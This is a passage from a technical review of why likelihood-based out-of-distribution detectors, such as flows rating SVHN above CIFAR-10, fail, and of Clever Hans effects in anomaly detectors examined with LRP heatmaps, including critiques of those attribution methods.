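Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported it for the same pairs of datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

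House numbers had slightly less probable codes than photographs, as they should, but their volume terms were so much higher that they outweighed this. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. It still rated the house numbers as more probable, so the volume term cannot be the only cause. For this version they derived an approximate formula for the gap in likelihood, which depends on how much the pixel values vary. In the first colour channel, the variances of all pixels add up to 49.6 for SVHN and 61.9 for CIFAR-10, and the other two channels show the same pattern. Because SVHN varies less and the two datasets have similar means, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, closer to the centre, where the density is higher. If this explanation is right, moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and it did for both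 datasets.

### High density where almost no samples fall

A simple example shows that a detector can fail this way even when its model is perfect. Suppose each normal input consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is exactly this distribution. Up to a constant, the log density of an input $x$ is $-\tfrac12\|x\|^2$. For normal inputs, $\|x\|^2$ averages 3,072, so the log density averages −1,536. If anomalies come from a Gaussian with the same mean but half the standard deviation, their $\|x\|^2$ averages 768 and their log density averages −384, which is 1,152 nats higher. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The log density of normal inputs has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so practically every anomaly gets a higher density than every normal input, and the AUROC is almost exactly 0.

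Yet the model would practically never generate such an anomaly. Nearly all of its samples lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$ from the origin, while the anomalies lie about 27.7 away. The density is $e^{1152}$, or about $10^{500}$, times higher at the shorter distance. But halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. Probability is density times volume, so the smaller volume outweighs the higher density, and the chance that a sample falls within 27.7 of the origin is below $10^{-424}$.

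Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that the same thing happens with images. A flow for CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, although it gives house numbers a higher density. They propose checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average $H$, the entropy of the model. An input $x$ is typical if

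$$\left|-\log p(x)-H\right|\le\epsilon.$$

The test flags inputs that are either too probable or too improbable. In practice, it estimates $H$ from the training images and averages the log densities of one or more test images. In the Gaussian example, it would easily catch the anomalies, because their log density is 29 standard deviations from the average.

But the typicality test still uses only the density of each image. An input whose 3,072 values are all 1 has $\|x\|^2=3072$, so the Gaussian model's typicality test accepts it as perfectly typical, even though it would be a blank image and the model's samples look like random noise.

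### The entropy of the unfamiliar data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, look at the entropy of the anomalies instead. If the anomalies come from a distribution $Q$, their average log likelihood under a model $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)-\mathbb{H}[Q].$$

The first term on the right contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $p$ matches $Q$ and grows as they differ more. The second contains the entropy of $Q$, which is lower for simpler or more concentrated data. In the Gaussian example, the divergence lowers the anomalies' average log-likelihood by 977 nats, but their entropy is 2,129 nats below that of the normal data, so their average log-likelihood is 1,152 nats higher than that of the normal data.

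This explains the direction of the failure, since house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, and digits are simpler than clothes. It also suggests why likelihood ratios help. These methods compare an image's likelihood under $p$ with its likelihood under a second model $r$, such as a general image model or an ordinary image compressor. The entropy of $Q$ cancels in the average log ratio, leaving only the difference between $Q$'s divergences from $r$ and $p$.

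However, the equation holds for any model and any data, including pairs on which detection works, so it doesn't explain why the divergence is small enough for the entropy to outweigh it. If no photograph in the true CIFAR-10 distribution could be a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and the divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that since nobody observes this, poor model fit may be part of the problem. They didn't run an experiment to compare the two terms.

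In a rough comparison using the 2018 figures, a flow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers, and one trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389. The entropy is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.332 bits per dimension is due to the divergence alone. Any explanation of the paradox therefore has to account for why a flow trained only on animals and vehicles models house numbers almost as well as one trained on them.

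### Coupling layers and neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the answer in the layers of the network. Flows such as Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers, each of which splits its input into two parts. It leaves the part $x_a$ unchanged and uses it to transform the other part:

$$y_b=(x_b+t(x_a))\odot\exp(s(x_a))$$

An ordinary neural network computes $t$ and $s$, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The layer is reversible because $x_a$ remains available to recompute both. The layer adds the sum of the entries of $s$ to the volume term, so training favours large values of $s$. But a large $s$ also magnifies $y_b$, and a code far from the origin is improbable. A large $s$ avoids this problem only if $-t(x_a)$ predicts $x_b$ accurately, because little then remains to magnify.

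For example, if the prediction for a pixel is off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the remainder by 10 to get 1, which adds $\log 10\approx 2.3$ nats to the volume term. If the prediction is off by only 0.01, the layer can multiply by 100 and add 4.6 nats. The result is again 1, so the code's likelihood is the same. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the network can predict its pixels from each other.

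In the usual design, a layer takes alternate pixels in a checkerboard pattern as input and predicts the rest. The neighbours of a black pixel are mostly black in any picture. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on clothes and inspected its layers, it predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits as well as those of clothes. Plain backgrounds produced especially large values of $s$. House numbers contain larger patches of a single colour than CIFAR-10 photographs, so their pixels are easier to predict.

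The layers also pass information to each other. Kirichenko and colleagues built a flow in which each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other half, so it could not simply copy neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted badly, but the later ones predicted the halves of handwritten digits almost perfectly, although the flow had trained only on images of clothes. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

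To test whether these mechanisms cause the failure, they changed the architecture in two ways. One was a "cycle-mask", which divides the image into quadrants and makes information from each quadrant pass through several layers before it can help predict that quadrant. The other was a narrow bottleneck inside the networks that compute $s$ and $t$. With clothes as normal data, both changes gave clothes a higher average likelihood than digits. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits without changing that of clothes. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, as normal data, house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces, though both changes narrowed the gap. The mechanisms therefore contribute to the failure, but blocking them didn't remove it completely.

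Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it separated the two datasets cleanly. But it still gave faces, which were not part of this training, about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that for any density one can construct another with the same values on all training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. Both densities fit the training data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

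### Model error and the limits of any detector

The Gaussian example assumes that the model is perfect. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue instead that models rate unfamiliar images as more probable because of model error. They reason that a house number could never be a sample from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, so its true density is zero and any positive value is a mistake. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

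The mistake can be very small. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible anomalies with a true probability of zero. A model assigns 1% of the total probability to the anomalies and 99% to the normal images, divided equally within each group. Each anomaly then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, while each normal image has $0.99\times10^{-6}$. The model ranks every anomaly above every normal image, even though 99% of its samples are normal. Its average negative log likelihood on normal images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. With 100 anomalies instead of 10,000, misplacing just 0.01% of the probability produces the same ranking, and the average rises only to 13.8156. Researchers who choose models by their likelihood on new normal images would hardly notice the error.

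Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, had already argued that a model with errors should be expected to assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar data. They add that because the entropy of real images is unknown, nobody can check whether the remaining divergence between the model and the true distribution is close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also reject the typical-set explanation, because it implies that images of house numbers are possible, though very rare, samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. They prove that if the two distributions overlap, every detector must make some errors. The proof is correct, but the objection is weak because the unavoidable errors may be negligible. In the Gaussian example the two distributions overlap everywhere, yet a threshold at a distance of 37.7 from the origin would misclassify fewer than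 one input in $10^{150}$.

Their other objection is better. Take a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The all-heads series is the most probable one, but it isn't typical, because typical series have about 75% heads. If we replace one series in the typical set with the all-heads series, the set stays the same size and its total probability rises slightly. So we can't call everything outside a typical set abnormal just because the set is small and contains nearly all the probability.

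The paper's most general result covers all detectors that score one input at a time, including those that know the normal distribution $P$ exactly. If all inputs are grouped by their anomaly score, another distribution $Q$ can produce every score as often as $P$ does while drawing from only some of the inputs in each group. At any threshold, the detector flags inputs from $Q$ as often as normal inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Such a $Q$ exists whenever enough of the groups contain more than one possible input.

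For example, suppose $P$ is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where the density depends only on the distance from the origin, and we flip the sign of a sample's second coordinate whenever its two coordinates have opposite signs. All samples now lie in two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin haven't changed, so neither the likelihood nor the typicality test can detect the difference. A detector that checks the signs would detect it but would miss other changes. No method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about the anomalies. Detectors may still be useful against the anomalies people care about, but a claim that one is better than another has to specify the anomalies.

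Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, combine the ideas of model error and high density in a tiny volume. Their explanation uses an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the image can change and still be the same kind of image. This number is lower for simple images.

They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model that mixes two distant Gaussians. One represents the normal data and is wide in two directions and very thin in the third, like a sheet. The other represents the anomalies and is wide in only one direction, like a thread. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.0001 in the thin ones, and only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. The density at the thread's centre is still about ten times the density at the sheet's centre. The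 failure arises only when the anomalies are simpler than the normal data. If they had more dimensions, a high density over all of them would imply a high probability, and the model would generate them.

Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and the intrinsic dimension of the model around it are high. They report that it matches or beats the best methods based on the same models. They also note that their argument explains how such a region can exist, while Kirichenko and colleagues explain why images of house numbers would fall into it.

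### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The typical-set and entropy explanations imply that even a perfect model could fail on house numbers, whereas a perfect model would succeed if Zhang and colleagues are right. Real photographs can't settle this because nobody knows their true distribution. An experiment could instead train increasingly accurate flows on artificial images from a program with known probabilities, then test them on simple anomalies that the program could never produce. If model error is the cause, the flows should eventually rate the anomalies as less probable than the normal images. If they still rated the anomalies as more probable however closely they matched the program, model error would be a poor explanation.

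In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution. A second Glow model, trained on 40,000 samples from the first, detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first model. So a less accurate model of the true distribution can be a better detector. But the first model gave every face a positive density, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with anomalies that are impossible under the true distribution.

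The bottleneck of Kirichenko and colleagues changed the flow but not the data, and it reversed whether clothes or digits were rated more probable. The entropy and intrinsic dimension of the datasets therefore can't determine the order on their own. Results from different papers also suggest this. With clothes as normal data and digits as anomalies, Kirichenko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.108 for RealNVP and 0.133 for Glow. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report 0.880 for a residual flow, which has no coupling layers, though they also enlarged the images.

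Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation either. The residual flow still failed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.026, and PixelCNN has no coupling layers. Predicting pixels from their neighbours is a more plausible common cause, since many image models do this in some form.

One could test this by scrambling the pixels of every image in both datasets in the same fixed way and retraining the flow. Scrambling leaves the entropies, the intrinsic dimensions and the true divergence between the datasets unchanged, but adjacent pixels no longer resemble each other. If house numbers then lost their advantage, that resemblance would be responsible for it. Zhang and colleagues describe the closest existing evidence, an experiment in which Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process neighbouring pixels together, with layers that connect all pixels equally.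 Detection improved on the difficult pairs of datasets, although the likelihoods got worse.

### Adding noise to correct the likelihood

Kim and Yoon reasoned that if simple anomalies receive high likelihoods because their entropy is low, adding noise should lower those likelihoods. They first added Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. The result fits the entropy explanation, but it fits the one based on neighbouring pixels equally well, because noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours.

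A real detector can't add noise only to the anomalies, because it hasn't yet identified them. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, sets the amount of noise for each image using a second network, a ResNet-152 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A memory bank stores this network's embeddings of all normal training images. SPEM finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the test image's embedding and those in the bank. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$ to the test image and computes the noisy image's likelihood under the flow. The standard deviation is 0.04 for an image with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

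Kim and Yoon also tested a variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, which has a standard deviation of $0.1\,(1-\lambda)$. For comparison, they used $\lambda$ alone as a score, without any flow. The table shows the AUROC for four of their ten pairs, with the normal data named first. The complexity score corrects the likelihood for the image's complexity.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
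|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Complexity | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Typicality (entropy) | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SPEM, noise only | 0.994 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older corrections fix the well-known failure but can make detection worse on other data. The likelihood ratio raises the AUROC for house numbers from 0.026 to 0.851, but lowers it from 0.979 to 0.087 when digits are normal and clothes are anomalous. The typicality score does worse than chance on faces. One would expect this from the proof by Zhang and colleagues, since each score improves detection of some anomalies at the expense of others.

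SPEM does well on all four pairs, and the noise-only variant does at least as well. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy affects a flow's likelihood more than an image's content does. Their results support this but also suggest that the flow contributes little to the detection. In the noise-only variant, the flow's output depends on the test image only through $\lambda$, so it can't contain information about the image that $\lambda$ lacks. Similarity alone equalled or beat this variant on all ten pairs. ResNet-152 and its memory bank do the detecting, and the flow only converts their output into a likelihood. ResNet-152 also has an advantage on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet includes many animals and vehicles.

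Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier trained a flow on embeddings from EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier, which raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN from 0.06 to 0.73. Kim and Yoon's simple similarity score reached 0.995 on the same pair. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks, but it provides no evidence that a density model is needed once good features are available.

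Kim and Yoon say they don't claim that SPEM outperforms similarity alone. To show that the flow can still contribute, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated normal images from anomalies only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82. But this test used SVHN as the normal dataset, where the flow's plain likelihood already scores above 0.99. The flow did add information to the weak similarity signal, but the combined detector was much worse than the flow alone.

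A test on MNIST-C, a set of digits with 15 kinds of corruption, shows more clearly what the flow adds. SPEM matched or beat similarity alone on corruptions that substantially change the image's entropy, but it did worse than similarity alone on geometric distortions, which mostly preserve entropy.

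## Three detectors whose alarms were traced back to pixels

Autoencoders and density models can fail visibly, by giving anomalies lower scores than normal inputs. A detector can also rank its test images correctly while responding to the wrong part of them. In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for such cases by tracing the anomaly scores of three detectors back to individual pixels. They concluded that all three sometimes give the right answer for the wrong reason, mainly because of their design and less because of the data.

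They called this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' small, unintended movements. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans could no longer answer when he couldn't see a human face. Researchers already used the name for image classifiers, including one that recognised horses by a watermark in the photographs. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) soon reported the same weakness in a one-class network.

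### Dividing a score among pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes an attribution by working backwards through a network. It divides the output, here the anomaly score, among the units that fed into it, then divides each unit's share among the units in the layer below, and so on until it reaches the pixels.

The rules for dividing come from deep Taylor decomposition, which *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced. A whole network is too complicated for a simple approximation, but each layer computes a fairly simple function. A Taylor expansion around a reference point, called the root point, splits that function's value into a term for each input. If every step preserves the total, the pixels' shares add up to the output. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) applied the method to the one-class support vector machine,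 an older type of detector, by rewriting the detector as a small network that pools distances. Kauffmann and colleagues extended this to the three steps of features, distances and pooling.

Their simplest detector is a kernel density estimator. It places a Gaussian bump on every training image and adds the bumps up, so an image far from all of them has a low density. Its score is a soft minimum over the squared distances $d_j=\|x-x_j\|^2$ to the training images. The pooling rule gives each training image a weight

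$$p_j=\frac{\exp(-\gamma d_j)}{\sum_k\exp(-\gamma d_k)},$$

which is largest for the nearest ones. A squared distance is a sum over pixels, so the distance rule simply reads off the terms. The heat on pixel $i$ is

$$R_i=\sum_j p_j\,(x_i-x_{ji})^2.$$

For example, a two-pixel image might have squared differences of 4 and 0 from one training image, and 1 and 5 from another. The distances are then 4 and 6, so with $\gamma=1$ the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the pixels receive 3.64 and 0.60. These add up to 4.24, but the score is 3.87, because the rule drops a correction that vanishes only for large $\gamma$.

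For an autoencoder, the heatmap value of each pixel is its squared reconstruction error $(x_i-r_i(x))^2$. This treats the reconstruction as fixed, although it depends on the input.

The deep detector needs further rules, because its distance is between feature vectors and the heat has to travel down through the network. Suppose unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$ and receives activations $a_j$ through weights $w_{jk}$. The share of input $j$ is

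$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\eta\,w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik}+\eta\,w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The user chooses $\eta$, which favours positive contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive 3 and −1 for $\eta=0$, 2.4 and −0.4 for $\eta=1$, and nearly 2 and 0 for a very large $\eta$. Each division adds up to 2, and the detector computes the same score whichever one the user prefers.

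### Digits and factory products

Kauffmann and colleagues tested the detectors on MNIST-C and MVTec AD because the locations of the anomalies are known in both. A program corrupts the MNIST-C digits, so the changed pixels can be identified, and the anomalies in MVTec AD are marked pixel by pixel.

They chose the width of the density estimator's bumps that made held-out normal images most probable. The autoencoder encoded each digit image as 64 numbers and each product image as 512. The deep one-class detector used features from an image classifier. For digits, they trained this classifier on handwritten letters, and for products, they used VGG-16, a standard pretrained network. A linear "whitening" step rescaled these features, and the score was the squared length of the resulting vector. They tuned the whitening for the best AUROC on a validation set that contained some anomalies, an advantage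 the other two detectors didn't have.

The deep detector's average AUROC over the 15 categories of MVTec AD was 0.879, compared with 0.636 for the density estimator and 0.631 for the autoencoder. On MNIST-C the autoencoder did best with 0.895, followed by the deep detector with 0.692 and the density estimator with 0.575.

To find suspicious successes, they defined a Clever Hans score:

$$100\times(\text{AUROC}-\text{cosine similarity of heatmap and true mask})$$

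The cosine similarity is 1 if the heatmap is proportional to the mask and 0 if they don't overlap. A high score means the detector ranks images well but its heat falls mostly outside the marked defect. The table lists the three highest scores for each detector on MVTec AD. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Detector | Category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Cosine similarity |
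|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimator | Wood | 0.947 | 62.6 | 0.32 |
| Density estimator | Grid | 0.717 | 61.4 | 0.10 |
| Density estimator | Zipper | 0.614 | 53.7 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.950 | 69.1 | 0.26 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 0.746 | 66.4 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 0.885 | 64.8 | 0.24 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 0.964 | 76.0 | 0.20 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 0.869 | 75.3 | 0.12 |
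| Deep one-class | Zipper | 0.924 | 74.9 | 0.18 |

The highest scores on MNIST-C were lower, from 31.9 for the density estimator on dotted lines to 59.7 for the deep detector on stripes.

The heatmaps suggest that the rest of the heat goes to textures, fine details and edges. On a wooden board with small holes, the density estimator's heatmap highlights the grain across the whole board, which obscures the holes. Ruff and colleagues show another board, with a liquid stain, where the heat again follows the grain and misses the stain. One of the bottles, photographed from above, has a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's heat lies on fine details near the outside. On an open zipper, the deep detector's heat follows the border between the fabric and the white background, and the opening gets little.

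The digits show similar patterns. When a dotted line crosses a digit, the density estimator's heatmap covers both the line and the entire digit. Another corruption reduces the digit to its outline, turning the inside from white to black. The autoencoder's heatmap marks only the outline, not the inside where the colour changed.

### The density estimator and the average image

Kauffmann and colleagues trace each failure to the detector's structure, and for the density estimator they give a derivation. Let $\bar d$ be the average of the squared distances from an input $x$ to the $N$ training images. Taking it out of the soft minimum gives

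$$s(x)=\bar d-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_j\exp\left(-\gamma(d_j-\bar d)\right).$$

In high-dimensional spaces the distances between random points become nearly equal, so the argument treats the exponents as small and replaces $\exp(t)$ with $1+t$. The deviations $d_j-\bar d$ add up to zero, which leaves a sum of $N$ and a score of $\bar d-\log(N)/\gamma$. The average squared distance to a set of points is the squared distance to their mean $\bar x$ plus a term for how spread out the points are:

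$$\bar d=\|x-\bar x\|^2+\frac1N\sum_j\|x_j-\bar x\|^2.$$

Only the first term depends on the input, so

$$s(x)\approx\|x-\bar x\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

The detector therefore roughly measures how far an image is from the average training image. The stripes of different boards don't line up, so they blur together in the average, and every new board differs from it along its entire grain. Suppose 50,000 grain pixels each differ from the average by 0.1, and 100 pixels in a hole differ by 1. The grain contributes $50{,}000\times0.1^2=500$ to the squared distance and the hole $100\times1^2=100$, so five sixths of the heat falls on flawless wood.

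The derivation requires $\gamma(d_j-\bar d)$ to be small, which nearly equal distances don't guarantee. With 50,000 independent pixels of variance 1, the squared distances from a typical image average 100,000 and have a standard deviation of about 550. This spread is only 0.55%, but $\gamma$ would still have to be far below 1/550. Choosing $\gamma$ by likelihood, as the study did, would make it about 1/4, and the nearest few images would then dominate the sum. The conclusion can still hold, because with 250 training images even the nearest is only about 1.5% closer than average. But pixels in real photographs depend on each other, so some training images may match much better than others, and the average image then predicts the score less well.

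The results on MNIST-C offer some support that doesn't rely on heatmaps. The average of many digits is blurry, so blurring a digit should bring it closer to the average and lower its anomaly score. The density estimator's AUROC was 0.080 and 0.081 on the two kinds of blur, which means it usually rated blurred digits as more normal than sharp ones. Brightening moves digits away from the average, and the estimator detected brightened digits perfectly. However, a detector that compared each digit with its nearest training example could show the same pattern, since blurred images tend to be closer to other images in general.

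The arithmetic for the wooden board explains the heatmap but not the AUROC of 0.947. A flawless board also gets about 500 from its grain, and if the grain contributes equally to good and defective boards, it can't be what separates them. Suppose the scores of good boards are normally distributed around 500 and a hole adds 100. If the grain's contribution has a standard deviation of 20, the AUROC is almost exactly 1 and the hole is responsible for it. If the standard deviation is 200, the AUROC is only 0.64, because ordinary differences in grain are often larger than 100. A typical heatmap looks the same in both cases, because it divides up the whole score of 600 rather than the 100 by which the defective board exceeds a typical good one.

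The heatmap thus supports the narrower claim that grain makes up most of the score and that unusual but harmless grain could cause a false alarm or hide the detector's failure to notice a defect. It doesn't show that the correct alarms depended on the grain. They would have if the defective boards in the test set happened to have more pronounced stripes, but nobody can determine that from the heatmap.

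*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) describes a related problem with two popular attribution methods, LIME and Shapley values. In its setting, a model predicts a quantity, and the anomaly is a gap between prediction and observation. Idé and Abe prove that these methods are "deviation-agnostic", meaning they explain the prediction the same way whether or not there is a gap. Their own method calculates how much each input would have to change to make the observation as likely as possible. LRP on an anomaly score does account for the distance from normal, but that distance includes the part that every normal image shares.

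### Bad copies and compressed features

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's problem to copies that lie far from the normal data. If the network returns something that isn't a plausible bottle, the difference between the input and the copy is a poor measure of how the input differs from real bottles. They suggest that the network reproduced the contamination in the contaminated bottle more easily than the ordinary detail around it, as one would expect from autoencoders' tendency to copy anomalies.

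But an autoencoder that reproduces the contamination and copies ordinary detail poorly should make the same errors on clean bottles, and its AUROC of 0.950 would then be hard to explain. The heatmap may be misleading because it treats the copy as fixed. The contamination passes through the encoder and can change the code, which can spoil the copy anywhere in the image. In that case, the contamination in the middle would be causing the errors near the outside. One test would be to replace the contamination with clean glass and see whether those errors shrink.

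The deep detector measures distance between features from a network trained as a classifier, which learns to ignore variation that doesn't matter for its classes. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the network's weights and pooling steps therefore almost certainly compress some of the directions in which an anomaly could occur. The detector's AUROCs support this argument. With features trained on letters, it scored 0.137 on brightened digits and 0.174 on foggy ones, far below chance, although the density estimator detected all the brightened digits from their raw pixels. On the metal grids in MVTec AD, the deep detector scored only 0.524.

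The study claims more broadly that structure matters more than data, "even though vast amounts of data points are available". The derivation for the density estimator and the deep detector's blind spots are good evidence that structure matters. But the study reports no experiment that varies the number of training images, so it can't show that more data wouldn't help. It also cites as evidence that different categories top the lists of different detectors. This is only partly true, since wood and grid are in the top three for both the density estimator and the autoencoder, and zipper is for both the density estimator and the deep detector. Some categories may be hard to explain with any heatmap.

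### Averaging the three detectors

Since the detectors fail in different ways, Kauffmann and colleagues combined them. They rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training images, then averaged the three. They call this a soft logical "or", in which one strong alarm is enough. If one detector gives an image a score of 6 and the others give 0, the average is 2. That is still extreme, because if the detectors' scores are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 0.58 on normal images. But a detector that gives an anomaly a lower score than normal images, as the density estimator does with blurred digits, pulls the average down.

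On MVTec AD, the combination had a lower average AUROC than the deep detector alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score. Kauffmann and colleagues rank it first of the four on the two measures together. Its heatmaps were still "relatively far from the ground-truth", but they covered more kinds of features and overlapped with the defects more often.

This is weak evidence for the remedy. The Clever Hans score includes the AUROC, so a detector can improve its score just by detecting anomalies less well. Averaging three heatmaps with errors in different places should also raise the overlap with the mask somewhat, whatever the detectors rely on. Kauffmann and colleagues expect the wider support to make the combination generalize better, but they didn't test it on anomalies or conditions outside the benchmark.

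### What a gap between heatmap and mask can mean

The Clever Hans score subtracts a cosine similarity from an AUROC, but the two have different scales. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, while the cosine similarity of an uninformative heatmap depends on the size of the defect. If the heat is uniform and the defect covers 1% of the image, the cosine similarity is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. A detector that guesses at random and has such a heatmap gets a score of 40, even though it can't tell anomalies from normal images. Similarly, the density estimator's third-highest score on MNIST-C is 31.0, for spattered digits. Its AUROC on them is 0.445, which is worse than chance, so the score can't mean that it is right for the wrong reasons.

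The ranking by score can also mislead. Wood tops the density estimator's list on MVTec AD because the detector ranks boards so well, even though wood's cosine similarity of 0.32 is the highest of the nine in the table.

A reliable detector can also get a high score. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes and its heat lies entirely inside the defect, spread evenly over a quarter of the defect's area, such as its outline. The cosine similarity is then 0.5 and the score is 50. The outline is often enough to detect a defect, and it may be all that distinguishes a stripe or a stain from its surroundings.

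Relying on pixels outside the defect isn't always a mistake either. To judge whether a patch of wood is too dark, a detector may need to know how bright the rest of the board is. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. It carries no information about the defect, but it helps remove irrelevant variation from a variable that does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that popular attribution methods give weight to suppressors. Experts who see a heatmap highlight an unexpected area therefore can't conclude from that alone that the model is wrong.

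The labels may also cover only part of an anomaly. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, built a benchmark of 215 recordings from a data storage system, each covering 171 measurements. They deliberately cut off servers, disconnected disks and killed processes, then labelled the measurements of the components they had targeted. But a server failure affects measurements across the whole system. A detector that responds to these side effects is responding to the failure, but under these labels it would be marked as using the wrong measurements.

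Even when a heatmap matches the defects well, it should be compared with a baseline. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) used a fixed blob in the middle of the image as a heatmap for MVTec AD. Within each defective image, the blob ranked defect pixels above the others with an average AUROC of 0.760, because products and defects tend to be near the centre. The 2020 study reports no such comparison.

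### Whether attributions describe the detector

The attribution method may also be at fault. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examined the theory behind LRP and found that it depends too heavily on the choice of root points. If the root points stay constant for small changes of the input, the method reduces to multiplying each input by its gradient, but if they vary with the input, the theory can justify any heatmap. The study also found that many root points in a small network lay outside the region where the Taylor expansion is valid. Earlier work by Sixt and others had shown that some LRP heatmaps don't change when the weights of the network's last layer are replaced with random numbers.

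Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Only classifiers trained on the first version could use the watermark as a clue, and they did, because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

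Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, two of them variants of LRP, to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average heat, however the classifier had been trained. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in heat, while whether it had been a useful clue during training explained 2% to 3%. The watermark got slightly more heat when it had been a useful clue. This difference was statistically significant but far too small for anyone to tell from a heatmap whether a classifier relied on the watermark. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge filter that doesn't involve the classifier.

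These results concern classifiers, and they don't affect the 2020 heatmaps equally. The heat on the wood grain is a squared difference between pixels, which is part of the density estimator's score. The autoencoder's errors on the bottle are likewise part of its score. In both cases the arithmetic is sound, but the cause of the alarm is uncertain. The deep detector's heatmaps depend on the LRP rules, and the border between dark fabric and a white background is the kind of edge that attracts heat regardless of what a network has learned. The zipper is therefore the weakest of the three examples. Repeating the analysis with random weights would show how much of that heatmap comes from the photograph alone.

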